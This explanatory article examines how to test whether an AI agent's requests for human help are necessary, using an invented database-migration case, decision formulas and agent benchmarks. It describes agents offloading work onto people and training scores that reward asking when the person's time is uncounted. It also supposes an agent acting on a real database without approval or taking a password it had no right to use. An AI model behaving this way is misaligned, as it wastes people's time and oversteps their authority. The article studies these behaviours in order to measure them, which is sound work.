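# Testing whether an AI agent's requests for human help are necessary

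## What makes a request for help necessary

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step, often for hours with nobody watching. An agent requests help whenever it asks a person for information, permission, access, labour or a check before it continues. For example, it might ask for a password or a decision.

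A request for help is necessary if, without it, the agent would fail, exceed its authority, or do worse by enough to outweigh the burden on the person. Offloading means asking a person to supply or do something the agent could have handled itself without unacceptable effort or expense. Making unnecessary requests is over-asking, leaving out necessary ones is under-asking, and the same agent can do both. People hand work to agents largely to save time, so over-asking defeats the purpose. It also distorts evaluation, since an agent that finishes its tasks by passing the difficult parts to a person looks more capable than it is.

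### One coding agent, three requests

In an invented case, Ines looks after the website of a small mail-order firm and wants it to record when each customer last logged in. She gives the job to a coding agent. The job requires a new column in the customer database, a migration (a script that alters the existing database to fit) and some automated tests. The agent gets the firm's code repository and a shell, a command line where it can run programs. Ines also tells it that it may do whatever it likes to the staging database, a copy of the real one that the firm uses for testing.

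Ten minutes in, the agent makes request A, asking Ines for the password to the staging database. Only she can open the vault where the password is stored, and the setup notes in the repository tell developers to get it from her. She pastes it into the chat.

In request B, the agent asks, "Should I write the tests in pytest or in unittest?" These are two common frameworks for testing Python code. Ines answers "pytest" but wonders why the agent had to ask, since all sixty test files in the repository already use it.

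The agent writes the migration correctly, then makes request C, "Please run this migration and paste the output." By now it has the shell, the password and Ines's blanket permission for staging. Ines opens a terminal, finds the right folder, runs the script and copies forty lines back into the chat. This takes her a quarter of an hour, including the time to remember what she was doing before.

Request A is necessary. B and C hand over work the agent could do itself, which takes little effort in B's case and a lot in C's. Small changes in the situation would change these verdicts. If half the test files used unittest, B would be a fair question. If Ines had withheld the shell, the agent could not have run anything, and C would be necessary with the same wording.

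### An older distinction

Psychologists distinguished necessary from unnecessary requests for help in schoolchildren long before the question arose for software. Sharon Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, described how earlier researchers had treated asking for help as a sign of dependence that a child ought to outgrow. She objected that they considered the drawbacks of asking but ignored those of not asking. Some children, for example, keep working on a problem without success or help to put off the judgement that they have failed. She proposed considering whether the child needed the help to reach the goal, and judging a child who could reach it "readily and economically without the mediation of others" differently from one who could not. Asking for help in the first case very nearly fits the definition of offloading, which also takes into account the resources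 needed to proceed alone.

Nelson-Le Gall also separated executive help-seeking, in which a student wants someone else to solve the problem, from instrumental help-seeking, in which the student asks for just enough help to solve it alone. She accepted that some problems call for executive help, so a request can be both executive and necessary. Request A is an example, because the agent needed Ines to hand over the finished article. This second distinction matters in schools because children are there to learn. Ines mostly wants her login column, so asking whether help was necessary applies to agents better than asking whether it builds mastery.

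Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger and their colleagues encountered the same problem in tutoring software. Their Geometry Cognitive Tutor takes students through problems step by step and offers increasingly specific hints, ending with a "bottom-out hint" that gives the student the answer to type in. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes how some students click through the hints too fast to read them and stop at the last one, which the researchers classed as abuse of the help. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) disputed part of this classification in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*. A student who needs a worked example may have no easier way to get one than to click through to the final hint, and those clicks look the same as those of a student who is abusing the help.

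Shih and colleagues used the logged times to estimate how long each student thought about the final hint, before and after typing in the answer. Longer thinking correlated with larger learning gains (0.48 among 18 students, and 0.41 among 19 others who also had to justify their answers). These groups are small, but the correlations hardly affect the objection, which is that identical requests can come from a student who needs the help and from one who is avoiding the work.

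### What an agent can ask for

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent runs the work and calls on a person much as it would call a piece of software. The paper sorts what the person can contribute into capabilities, information and authority. A slightly finer division helps in judging need, because need means something different for information, access, labour, a check and permission.

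An agent needs information from a person only if it cannot find the answer itself with reasonable effort and the answer would make a difference. Request B fails because the answer was in the repository. A question about the web server's time zone would fail if the agent meant to store every login in universal time anyway, because the answer would make no difference. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) advises designers to have agents ask at points where the answer would change what happens next, since clarification takes effort.

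Whether an agent "cannot find the answer itself" depends partly on how long it searches, since with enough time it can find nearly anything that somebody once wrote down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the choice between searching and asking. When a requirement is missing, the agent can search existing records for it, which takes time from its other work, or ask a person who is often unavailable. The agent has to ask about things nobody wrote down, such as whether Ines would rather have the feature today or have it tidy. In other cases, the agent already has the answer when it asks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, counted 609 questions, 53% of which concerned something the user had already stated.

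When an agent asks for access or a tool, it needs the person if it has no legitimate way to get it alone. Request A is necessary even if the agent could guess the staging password or find it in a file that a colleague of Ines left readable by mistake, because what an agent "could have done itself" includes only what it had the authority to do.

The most obvious kind of necessary help is labour the agent can't do itself, such as holding a real phone to see whether the login page works on it. Tang and colleagues list interaction with the external world, along with creativity and some kinds of judgement, among the contributions that remain difficult for AI. An agent with a shell does not need a human to run a script.

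It is harder to judge whether a request to check the agent's work is necessary. The agent can continue without the check, and most of the time nothing bad would follow. Whether the check is necessary depends on the errors the person would catch and how long she would spend looking for them. If the agent can run a test that catches the same errors, the check is mostly unnecessary. If only Ines would notice that the new column breaks the accountant's monthly export, her check may be quite useful. A single task is often not enough to tell whether a check is needed, because the error that would have justified it may not occur.

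Unlike all of these, permission can be necessary even when the answer makes no difference to success, because the decision belongs to someone else. Suppose the migration has worked on staging and the agent turns to the real customer database. Its script is sound, a careless setup has given it the access it needs, and it would very probably succeed. It must still ask Ines, because she approved only the staging run. If the agent went ahead without asking, a task-completion score would not reflect the lapse and might even reward the agent for finishing sooner.

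*AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, distinguishes permission to inspect a report from permission to open the underlying records or to modify the system that holds them, and advises users not to rely on the agent to infer such limits from the goal. Whether an agent needs to ask permission therefore depends on what the person has already granted. Ines has approved all commands on staging, so an agent that asks her before each one is over-asking. On the real database, the agent should ask her "May I run this?" rather than "Please run this", because she has to make the decision but doesn't have to run the command herself.

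### Why an agent asks when it need not

Request C has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have misjudged its own ability. Perhaps it tried to reach the staging database before it had the password, failed, and kept assuming it had no access. It may also be following a habit or an instruction. A model trained on years of conversations in which assistants had no shell could easily learn to hand commands to the user, and a firm may have instructed it to involve a person before any migration. Or asking may take the agent less effort than doing the work.

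Ines loses the same fifteen minutes in each case, so all of these requests are offloading in their effect. Incentives drive the offloading only when the agent asks because asking takes less effort than doing the work. A reminder that the shell can reach the database should fix a misjudgement, and a change of orders should fix requests the agent makes because it was told to ask. Instructions do seem to matter a great deal. On tasks that called for an action, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review first, compared with 16% where the user told them to act. The user invited many of those questions, so it would be odd to count them against the agent.

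Neither remedy would do much about an agent that already knows it can do the work. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* describes a similar problem with students, quoting a 2007 suggestion by Roll, Aleven, McLaren and Koedinger that students may already have the right help-seeking skills but prefer the correct answer now to a benefit later. If so, teaching students to recognise when they need help would not solve the problem, and the harder task is to get them to use what they know.

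An agent can learn to ask for help because asking scores higher than doing the work itself. Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule marks each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the rule rewards a finished task and deducts a little for every minute the agent works and every token (word fragment) it produces. To run the migration itself, the agent has to write a command and, if something goes wrong, work through error messages and further attempts. To ask Ines, it writes one sentence, and she will probably sort out small problems along the way. If the clock stops while the agent waits, the score leaves out her quarter of an hour. Both attempts finish the task, but the one with the request scores higher, so training pushes the agent towards asking, even if the agent doesn't intend anything.

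*When Should AI Agents Ask?* has a similar asymmetry. In its model, a search takes up a period of the agent's time, but the agent can work on other tasks while it waits for an answer to a question. Asking is limited mainly by the assumption that all the tasks share one person, who is available only some of the time. Without that limit, the agent would have little reason to search. How strongly real training encourages asking over searching is an empirical question. Training can also discourage asking, because if nobody is there to answer, a request wastes a step and the agent may learn to guess.

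### Why a request rate cannot tell need from offloading

The easiest thing to measure is an agent's request rate, the share of tasks, questions or steps on which it asks for help. This rate doesn't distinguish necessary requests from unnecessary ones. Two agents that each ask for help on 30 of 100 tasks have the same 30% request rate, even if one would have failed all 30 without help, while the other would have completed all 30 alone and fails 30 others without asking.

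The rate of requests also changes for reasons unrelated to offloading. It rises on harder tasks, as it should. Agents that ask mostly on hard tasks will also fail more often on the tasks where they asked, so simply comparing tasks with and without requests would make asking look harmful. Weaker agents have more to ask about than stronger ones. Vague instructions also raise the rate because they leave gaps that only the person can fill. If Ines had written "sort out the login thing", a good agent would have asked several questions. A high rate may therefore mean that the agent is offloading work, that the tasks are too hard for it, or that its instructions are vague. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since a new version that asks less may be doing more by itself or guessing more.

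The measured rate of help abuse depends on what counts as a single action. LearnLab reports that Aleven and colleagues, in a study of one unit of the geometry tutor, found that students abused hints on 36% of their actions, but only 14% when a run of rapid clicks was treated as one action. The same problem arises when an agent spreads one question over four messages, which could count as one request or four.

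To tell whether a child needed help, Nelson-Le Gall first found out what the child would have answered alone. Third and fifth graders gave a tentative solution to a task, could then seek help, and had to give a final solution. Help was necessary if the tentative solution was wrong and unnecessary if it was right. The two grades had about the same number of right tentative solutions, so they needed help about equally often, but the fifth graders sought more of the necessary help and finished with fewer wrong answers. She thought the younger children might have judged less accurately what they knew, or might not have trusted their own impressions of their work.

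Shields, Calabro and Selmeczy (2024) observe that earlier studies of help-seeking did not directly examine whether help improves long-term retention. This gap matters much more for teaching than for someone who just wants an agent to run a migration. The bigger problem with using the design to test agents is that an agent that stops to ask for help usually gives no tentative answer, so the evaluator has to obtain one, for instance by rerunning the task without the help.

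## How necessity is calculated

An agent should ask for help when the score it can expect with help, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the score it can expect without. If a correct result earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the expected score is simply the probability of success. Let p be the agent's chance of succeeding alone, q its chance of succeeding with help, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

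q − c > p

Suppose the agent is 75% confident in its own answer and could ask somebody who is right 95% of the time. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and asking carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.10, the agent's expected score is 0.85 if it asks and 0.75 if it goes ahead alone, so it should ask. If the penalty is 0.30, its expected score from asking falls to 0.65, so it should go ahead alone. The two choices have equal expected scores when the penalty is 0.20.

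The time a person spends helping has to be converted into the same units as the score, so somebody has to decide how much of that time the result is worth. If Ines values the finished login column at two and a half hours of her time, a request that takes her fifteen minutes counts as a loss of 0.10 points. If she values it at a full working day, the same request counts as a loss of about 0.03.

Permission falls outside this arithmetic, because going ahead without Ines's approval is not one of the choices open to the agent.

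Decision theorists call the gain from an answer, before any deduction for asking, the value of information. It is the expected score of an agent that chooses after hearing the answer, minus the expected score of one that chooses without it. In the example, the agent has two options and thinks the first is right with probability 0.75. If the person names the second, the agent should switch, because the second is now right with probability 0.86, given the agent's earlier belief and assuming that the agent and the person make mistakes independently. Following the person's answer raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.95, so the answer is worth 0.20.

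Now suppose the agent starts out 97% confident in the first option. If the person names the second, the first is still more likely to be right, with a probability of 0.63. The agent would choose the first option whatever the person said, so asking wouldn't help, even if it took no time or effort. Request B is similar, because once the agent has seen sixty test files written in pytest, Ines's reply is very unlikely to change which framework it uses.

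The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own chances. Suppose the penalty for asking is 0.30, and the agent believes it has a 75% chance of success when the true figure is 50%. It will go ahead alone and score 0.50 on average, whereas asking would have scored 0.65. The difference of 0.15 is its regret, the score lost compared with the best choice available at that point. An evaluator who knows the true rates would count this as under-asking, even though the agent applied the rule correctly to its own estimate.

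### Deciding in the middle of a task

An agent on a long task can ask now, ask later or not ask at all, and it learns more about its chances of success as it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) calculates when a small language model should stop partway through an answer and hand over to a larger, more reliable one. The same calculation works for a human helper if it accounts for the person's time.

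The small model has T steps in total and has completed t of them. Its chance of finishing with a correct answer, given the evidence so far, is B. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ once, and a wrong final answer costs L. The helper is right with probability q. If the small model carries on to the end, it can expect to pay (T − t)κ for the remaining steps and (1 − B)L for possible errors. If it hands over now, it can expect to pay γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

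B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. It rises when the helper is more reliable, when errors are penalized more heavily (as long as handing over is penalized more than finishing the remaining steps), and when more steps remain. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.90, γ is 0.15, L is 1, κ is 0.002 and there are 40 steps. At the last step the threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, as in the simple rule above. After the first step, the 39 remaining steps raise it to 0.828.

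The formula also shows how offloading can raise an agent's score when the score leaves out the person's time. In that case, γ is close to zero and the threshold is at least q, so the agent scores best by asking whenever the person is even slightly more reliable than it is.

This threshold is based on comparing handing over now with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. In the simulation, the small model is right on 60% of queries, so it starts well below 0.828 and hands over 62% of queries after a single step. Shaikh finds a better policy by working backwards from the last step, at each step comparing the penalty for handing over with the expected penalty for taking one more step and choosing well afterwards. Under this policy, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the end. Waiting is usually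 worthwhile because another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and brings new evidence.

The patient policy handed 40% of queries to the helper and got 96.0% right, while the simpler rule handed over 68%, got 93.4% right and cost more. These figures come from a simulation built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from the fact that 96.0% beats the helper's own accuracy of 90%, because the simulated helper is equally good on easy and hard queries. A first trial with two real coding models confirmed two of three predictions, but it used one fixed threshold and so didn't test the patient policy.

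The general point still seems sound. Opening one test file takes an agent almost no effort and settles request B, so the agent should do that before it asks. Waiting is less worthwhile when each step carries a larger penalty. With a penalty ten times as large, the best policy in the simulation hands over almost everything immediately.

An agent's mistaken confidence does more damage than the simplicity of its threshold rule. Shaikh proves that applying the simple threshold to an estimate of B, instead of the true probability, adds an average loss of at most L times the average error in the estimate. In one version of the simulation, 30% of the queries the small model would get wrong produced the same signals as those it would get right. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of queries the model handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though it needed more help.

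A person can also help more than once in the same task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, studied agents doing simulated household jobs, such as finding an object that somebody may have moved, with the option of getting help at every step. They write p_help(s) for the chance of eventual success if the agent gets help in situation s, and p_nohelp(s) for the chance if it doesn't. Success earns one point and each use of help costs r. The agent should ask when

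p_help(s) − p_nohelp(s) > r × (extra uses of help)

The extra uses of help include any later requests that the first one leads to. Suppose the penalty per request, r, is 0.10 and help would raise the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.70. A single request is worth making because the gain of 0.20 exceeds the penalty. But if the help leaves the agent in a situation it can't handle, and it has to ask twice more to get the same gain, the total penalty is 0.30 and the requests aren't worth making.

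Min and colleagues tested a rule that has the agent ask for help whenever its chance of success drops below a fixed level. The agent kept switching back and forth, because help improved the situation, the agent took over again, the situation got worse, and the agent asked again. On the harder type of job, the agent succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, or 7.8 uses per job. A policy trained to weigh the benefit of help against its use succeeded 62.5% of the time with about one use per job. With a similar amount of help, the fixed-level rule succeeded 42.5% of the time, slightly less than asking at random (47.5%).

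The help came from a better-trained model, and the trained policy beat random asking by only six test jobs out of 40. Still, the result illustrates why an evaluator can't assume that an agent having difficulty needs help, since help may change very little even when the agent is in serious trouble.

### What reruns can estimate

When a person answers an agent's request and the task succeeds, an evaluator can't observe whether it would have succeeded without the answer. The evaluator can estimate this with counterfactual runs, which repeat the same task and change only the help. In some runs, the agent cannot ask or gets no answer. In others, it already has the information, tool or permission it asked for. Repeating both kinds of run gives a success rate with help, h, and a success rate without it, n.

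The difference h − n is the benefit of the help, which the evaluator can compare directly with its cost. A different measure, the probability of necessity, applies to runs that have already succeeded. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. For a request, it is the chance that a run that succeeded with help would have failed without it.

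The two success rates don't determine this probability, because the same run can't happen both with and without help. Suppose 90% of runs succeed with help and 85% succeed without it. Both patterns below would produce these rates in 100 runs.

| What would happen to the run | Help never hurts | Help hurts as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 85 | 75 |
| Succeeds only with help | 5 | 15 |
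| Succeeds only without help | 0 | 10 |
| Fails either way | 10 | 0 |

In both patterns, 90 runs succeed with help and 85 without. In the first, 5 of the 90 successes needed the help, so the probability of necessity is 5/90, or 0.056. In the second, 15 of the 90 needed it, so the probability is 0.167. More reruns would measure the two rates more precisely but could not tell the evaluator which pattern is the true one. If help never hurts, the probability of necessity is

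(h − n) / h

Tian and Pearl show that without that assumption, this formula gives only the lower bound (the bound is zero if help lowers the success rate). The upper bound is the smaller of h and 1 − n, divided by h.

Help can make an agent perform worse, for example if Ines pastes an old password or misunderstands the question. Min and colleagues saw a less obvious case, in which help took an agent into situations unlike those in its training, and the agent then began trying actions that the task didn't allow.

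Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get a single value by assuming instead that the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it are independent once everything else that affects the outcome is fixed. In the example, the probability of necessity would then equal the failure rate without help, 0.15. They consider the assumption reasonable when all the other influences on the outcome are observable. The assumption is plausible for reruns of one request from the same saved point, where little varies except chance. It is poor for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because a hard task is likely to fail both with and without help. The evaluator would therefore have to calculate the probability separately for each task.

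The figure of 0.15 also needs careful interpretation, because the probability of necessity can be above zero even when help makes no difference to the agent's success rate. If an agent fails one run in ten by bad luck, with or without help, the independence assumption gives a probability of necessity of 0.10. The difference h − n is a better measure of whether a request was worthwhile.

All these formulas require the evaluator to decide which runs get help. In ordinary logs the agent decides, and because it asks more often on harder tasks, help can look harmful. For example, an agent might succeed on 32 of the 40 tasks where it asks for help (80%) and 54 of the 60 where it doesn't (90%).

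The evaluator now runs all 100 tasks without help, and 70 succeed. If the 60 tasks where the agent hadn't asked for help turn out as before, they account for 54 of those successes, and the 40 tasks where it had asked account for the other 16. If help never hurts, those 16 tasks are among the 32 that succeeded with help, so the other 16 needed it and the probability of necessity is 0.5. Tian and Pearl give a general formula for combining logs with experiments in this way. Without the assumption that help never hurts, the probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75.

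These examples score each run as a pass or a fail. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives corresponding bounds for results in ordered grades, such as a migration that works, works with warnings or fails. When there are only two grades, these bounds reduce to Tian and Pearl's.

### Twenty reruns of requests A, B and C

Suppose an evaluator reruns each of Ines's three requests 20 times with the help and 20 times without it. In the runs without help, the agent gets a message that nobody is available and that it should carry on. A run counts as a failure if the agent guesses the password or takes it from a file it had no right to use. The counts are invented.

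| Request | Successes with help | Successes without help | Difference in points (95% interval) | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the staging password | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 95 (70 to 99) | 1.00 |
| B, pytest or unittest | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 (−21 to 21) | 0 to 0.11 |
| C, running the migration | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 (−17 to 27) | 0.06 to 0.17 |

The intervals use Newcombe's method, which suits small counts. The last column treats the observed rates as exact, so the ranges shown understate the uncertainty about the probability of necessity.

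Twenty reruns are plenty for request A. With zero successes in 20, the true success rate without the password could still be as high as 17%, but even at the low end of the interval, the password's benefit is 70 percentage points, which far outweighs the effort Ines spent pasting it. The two bounds on the probability of necessity are equal here because no run succeeds without the help.

The final results for request B are less informative than they look, because the interval allows a benefit of up to 21 points, while the burden on Ines of answering "pytest" is equivalent to perhaps one point. The evaluator learns more by checking what the agent did when nobody answered. If the agent chose pytest in all 20 of those runs, Ines's answer would have given it no new information, and the failures must have other causes.

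Request C took Ines a quarter of an hour, which is equivalent to 0.10 points at her valuation of two and a half hours. The estimated benefit is 0.05, so on the best estimate the request was unnecessary. But the interval runs up to 27 points, so 20 reruns don't rule out that her help was worth the time.

For C, the evaluator should also find out how often the agent asks when it can do the step itself. In another 20 runs, the agent starts just before the request, confirms that it can reach the staging database, and is free to ask or to run the migration. Suppose it still asks Ines in 14 of them, a request rate of 70% (interval 46% to 88%). Together with its 17 successes out of 20 when left alone, this is fairly good evidence of offloading, though the evaluator can't tell from the counts whether the cause is a misjudgement, a habit or an incentive.

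Small differences take far more reruns to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 680 runs with help and 680 without. A difference between 90% and 70% needs only about 60 of each. In the 90% and 85% case, about 330 of each would narrow the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate.

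Showing that C's benefit of 5 points is less than the 10 points needed to justify the request takes about as many runs as showing that the benefit exists, because both differences are 5 points. An evaluator could spread the runs over many similar requests instead of repeating one. The result would then describe the average request of that kind, and would depend on both the number of different requests and the total number of runs.

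### Rerunning from the moment of the request

It is better to start each rerun at the moment the agent asked for help than to restart the whole task, because after a full restart the agent may take a different route and never reach the same request.

To rerun the agent from that moment, the evaluator first restores the files, databases and running programs as they were then. For request C, this includes the staging database. If the first rerun adds the new column and nobody removes it, later reruns will fail because the column already exists. The evaluator then gives the agent the unaltered record of its earlier messages and commands, changes one thing (such as Ines's reply), and lets the agent continue to the end. The evaluator repeats this many times and makes control reruns from the same point with nothing changed. If the control reruns don't behave like the original run, the restoration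 has gone wrong, and any difference between the other reruns is suspect.

When the help consists of words, as in requests A and B, changing one thing is easy because the evaluator can add or remove a line of the conversation. For C, the evaluator has to run the migration as well as supply its output. Otherwise the agent's record would show a new column that isn't in the database, and the agent would probably fail for that reason alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe the reverse problem, in which an evaluator removes an error from the agent's record but leaves the damage it did in place.

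They mainly criticize the common practice of having a person or a language model read a finished transcript and name the cause of a failure. A reader can see what happened before the failure but not whether it would have happened anyway. They want any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history to be based on an actual rerun from a saved point, with only that thing changed. They also want a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. The agreement has to be exact for comparing individual runs, but for comparing success rates, restored and original runs only need to give the same results on average, within a margin fixed in advance. By this standard, reading the transcript of request C could suggest that Ines's help was unnecessary but could not establish it.

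A restoration can easily go wrong, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found when they tested their own. They used 24 saved points in a test environment where tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so that any difference had to come from the environment. At each point they restored five identical copies with the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random events. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies didn't record how far through the random sequence the original run had got. When they saved and restored that position too, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

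Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault, so the controls also need to compare them with the original run. In another environment, restoring a database file had no effect and produced no error message. The restore worked only after the researchers reset connections that still held the old data in memory. Anyone rerunning a migration could easily have the same problem.

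The faulty copies never changed the final grade, because the script kept retrying failed tools until they worked. An imperfect restoration might therefore be good enough for an evaluator who counts only successes. But a language model may respond to an unexpected tool failure by changing its plan or asking for help, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how much difference that makes.

Exact replay is even harder when the model runs on another company's servers. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model and compared four pairs of replies, none of which matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the hosting company may have ignored the seed. Even at a temperature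 of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, rounding errors can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. An evaluator testing a hosted agent will usually have to compare success rates over many reruns.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used a simpler replay on an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In their omission test, they deleted one document from the results of one search, kept the earlier logged steps unchanged, and let the agent continue. They repeated this for every document the agent had read on a sample of 1,000 questions, which gave 23,322 observations after they dropped runs with only one turn. For each observation, they compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns with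 those of the original run. They set the temperature to zero and used identical hardware, but acknowledged that this doesn't make a language model fully deterministic. Control replays with nothing deleted would show how many of the changes came from the remaining randomness.

The same test would work for a person's replies. Its results also show why an evaluator should be careful about judging a reply by how useful it looks. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A model given only the question and a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party rated the passage as useless. The agent still needed the passage because it had to search for her name next. Across all observations, how useful a document looked on its own had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (−0.026).

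Deleting a document typically had no effect on any of the three measures. On average, the final answers were very slightly better without the document. Some documents must therefore have misled the agent, unless leftover randomness explains the difference. If a person's answers can also mislead it, an evaluator should report both bounds on the probability of necessity instead of assuming that help never hurts.

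## Experiments that give the agent the tool or permission it asked for

An evaluator can learn what an agent was short of by giving it the tool or permission it seemed to lack when it asked for help, then letting it continue while it can still ask the person. This differs from taking help away, which tests whether the agent could have managed alone.

Suppose Ines had withheld the shell, so the agent couldn't run anything when it made request C ("Please run this migration and paste the output"). The evaluator gives the agent a shell that reaches the staging database and reruns the task 20 times from that request. Each run ends in one of four ways. The counts are invented.

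| What the agent does once it has the shell | Runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the shell and succeeds | 12 | It needed access, not Ines's labour |
| Leaves the shell unused and succeeds | 2 | It needed neither |
| Still asks Ines to run the migration | 4 | Offloading, or deference to her |
| Fails | 2 | Access was not the obstacle |

The 12 successes with the shell suggest that Ines could have granted access once instead of spending a quarter of an hour helping. They don't prove that the agent needed the shell, because agents sometimes use a tool just because it's available. To test whether it did, the evaluator also needs runs with neither the shell nor Ines's help. If those nearly always fail, the agent needed one or the other. In the two runs where the agent ignored the shell, it might have saved the script to the repository, where the firm's automatic test system ran it.

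The four repeated requests are the hardest to interpret. An agent that has a shell and still asks Ines to type the command may be offloading work to her, but it may also have overlooked the new tool, or be deferring to an instruction or to Ines. To rule out these other explanations, the evaluator can rerun the test with a message saying that the agent has a shell on staging and may use it without asking. If the requests stop, the agent was deferring to Ines or had overlooked the shell. If they continue, offloading is the better explanation, though habit would produce the same result. The message shouldn't tell the agent to run the migration itself, because that would test whether it follows orders.

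If the agent's migration fails, the result should also be compared with what happens when Ines runs it. If it fails for her too, the script is probably wrong. If it works for her, she contributed something besides access. She may have noticed that the agent had named the wrong folder.

### The telecom tasks in τ²-bench

The closest thing to a large experiment of this kind is *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tests customer-service agents in a simulated phone company. The agent works on the support desk, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records, and the customer has 30 for reading and changing a simulated phone, such as a switch for airplane mode. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check or change anything on it.

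The telecom test has 114 tasks, in which the customer has no service, no mobile data or no picture messaging. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the fault is gone. The researchers ran each task four times and compared three modes for two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini.

- In the default mode, the customer operates the phone and the agent has to talk the customer through it.
- In the no-user mode, there is no customer. The agent holds every tool, including those for the phone, and starts from a written ticket that summarises the problem and lists the criteria for success.
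- In the oracle-plan mode, the customer is back, and the agent receives the full sequence of steps that solves the problem, both its own and the customer's.

Success was 18 percentage points lower in the default mode than in the no-user mode for gpt-4.1, and 25 points lower for o4-mini. The default rates were 34% and 42%, so the models must have solved roughly 52% and 67% of the tasks when they held all the tools. Full access made a large difference, but gpt-4.1 still failed on about half the tasks and o4-mini on about a third. The gap between the modes was 30 to 40 points on short tasks and under 20 on long ones. In the default mode, hardly any run succeeded on a task that took more than seven actions, and the agent would have failed many of the longest tasks with or without control of the phone.

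The oracle plan supplies information instead of access. Both models did better with it than in the default mode, and o4-mini gained more, so some of the failures came from not knowing what to do. But when the researchers replaced the company's policy document with a more detailed step-by-step version, results improved slightly in the other two modes and got worse for both models in the oracle-plan mode. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra procedure confused agents that already had the plan.

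The 18 and 25 points can't be attributed to access alone. In the no-user mode, the agent also gets a clear ticket with success criteria, which in the default mode it has to piece together by questioning the customer. The no-user mode also removes the conversation, which eliminates misunderstandings and the simulated customer's mistakes. If an agent gained 10 points from the ticket and 8 from the tools, the published comparison couldn't separate the two effects.

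The comparison also covers whole tasks, so an evaluator can't use it to identify which requests were necessary. In the default mode, only the customer can operate the phone, so a request to switch off airplane mode is necessary whenever that setting is the fault. In the no-user mode, the agent has nobody to ask, so it can't offload work and the third outcome in the table above can't occur. The test measures how much less often an agent succeeds when it has to work through another person. To measure whether requests are necessary, the evaluator would keep the customer, the conversation and the missing ticket, and add only remote control of the phone. Any request for the customer to press a button would then be informative.

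Repeating the comparison on success rates would show little for the best newer models. They solve about 99% of the tasks on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, which uses the mode with a customer, so controlling the phone themselves could add at most one point. Published scores for newer models seem to cover only this mode, and the abstract of *τ²-Bench* for the 2026 ICML conference still gives the older results, with success rates of 34% to 49% and a drop of about 20%. A model that succeeds 99% of the time may still send a customer through unnecessary menus, so an evaluator of current models would have to count requests and measure the customer's time.

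### How a new tool changes behaviour

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an agent a tool can change more than what the agent is able to do. Any experiment that grants a tool assumes this doesn't happen, and that assumption can fail badly. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. One question in each pair needed a tool, such as a weather lookup for "What is the current weather in Paris?" The other needed only general knowledge of the same subject, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

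Six models answered the same general-knowledge questions under matched conditions. They got 98.2% right without a tool, but only 63.5% right when the weather lookup (or the equivalent for the subject) was available but unnecessary. Because the questions didn't change, the models had the knowledge in both cases.

Some models called the tool when they shouldn't have. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 76% of the questions, and its success rate fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool on only 7.8% of questions, but its success rate fell further, from 99.4% to 23.4%. It correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the tool was present. Adding the tool apparently led it to respond as if its role were limited to what the tool did. Success rates hardly changed for two of the models, one of which, Grok 4.1 Fast, answered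 every question correctly with the tool present.

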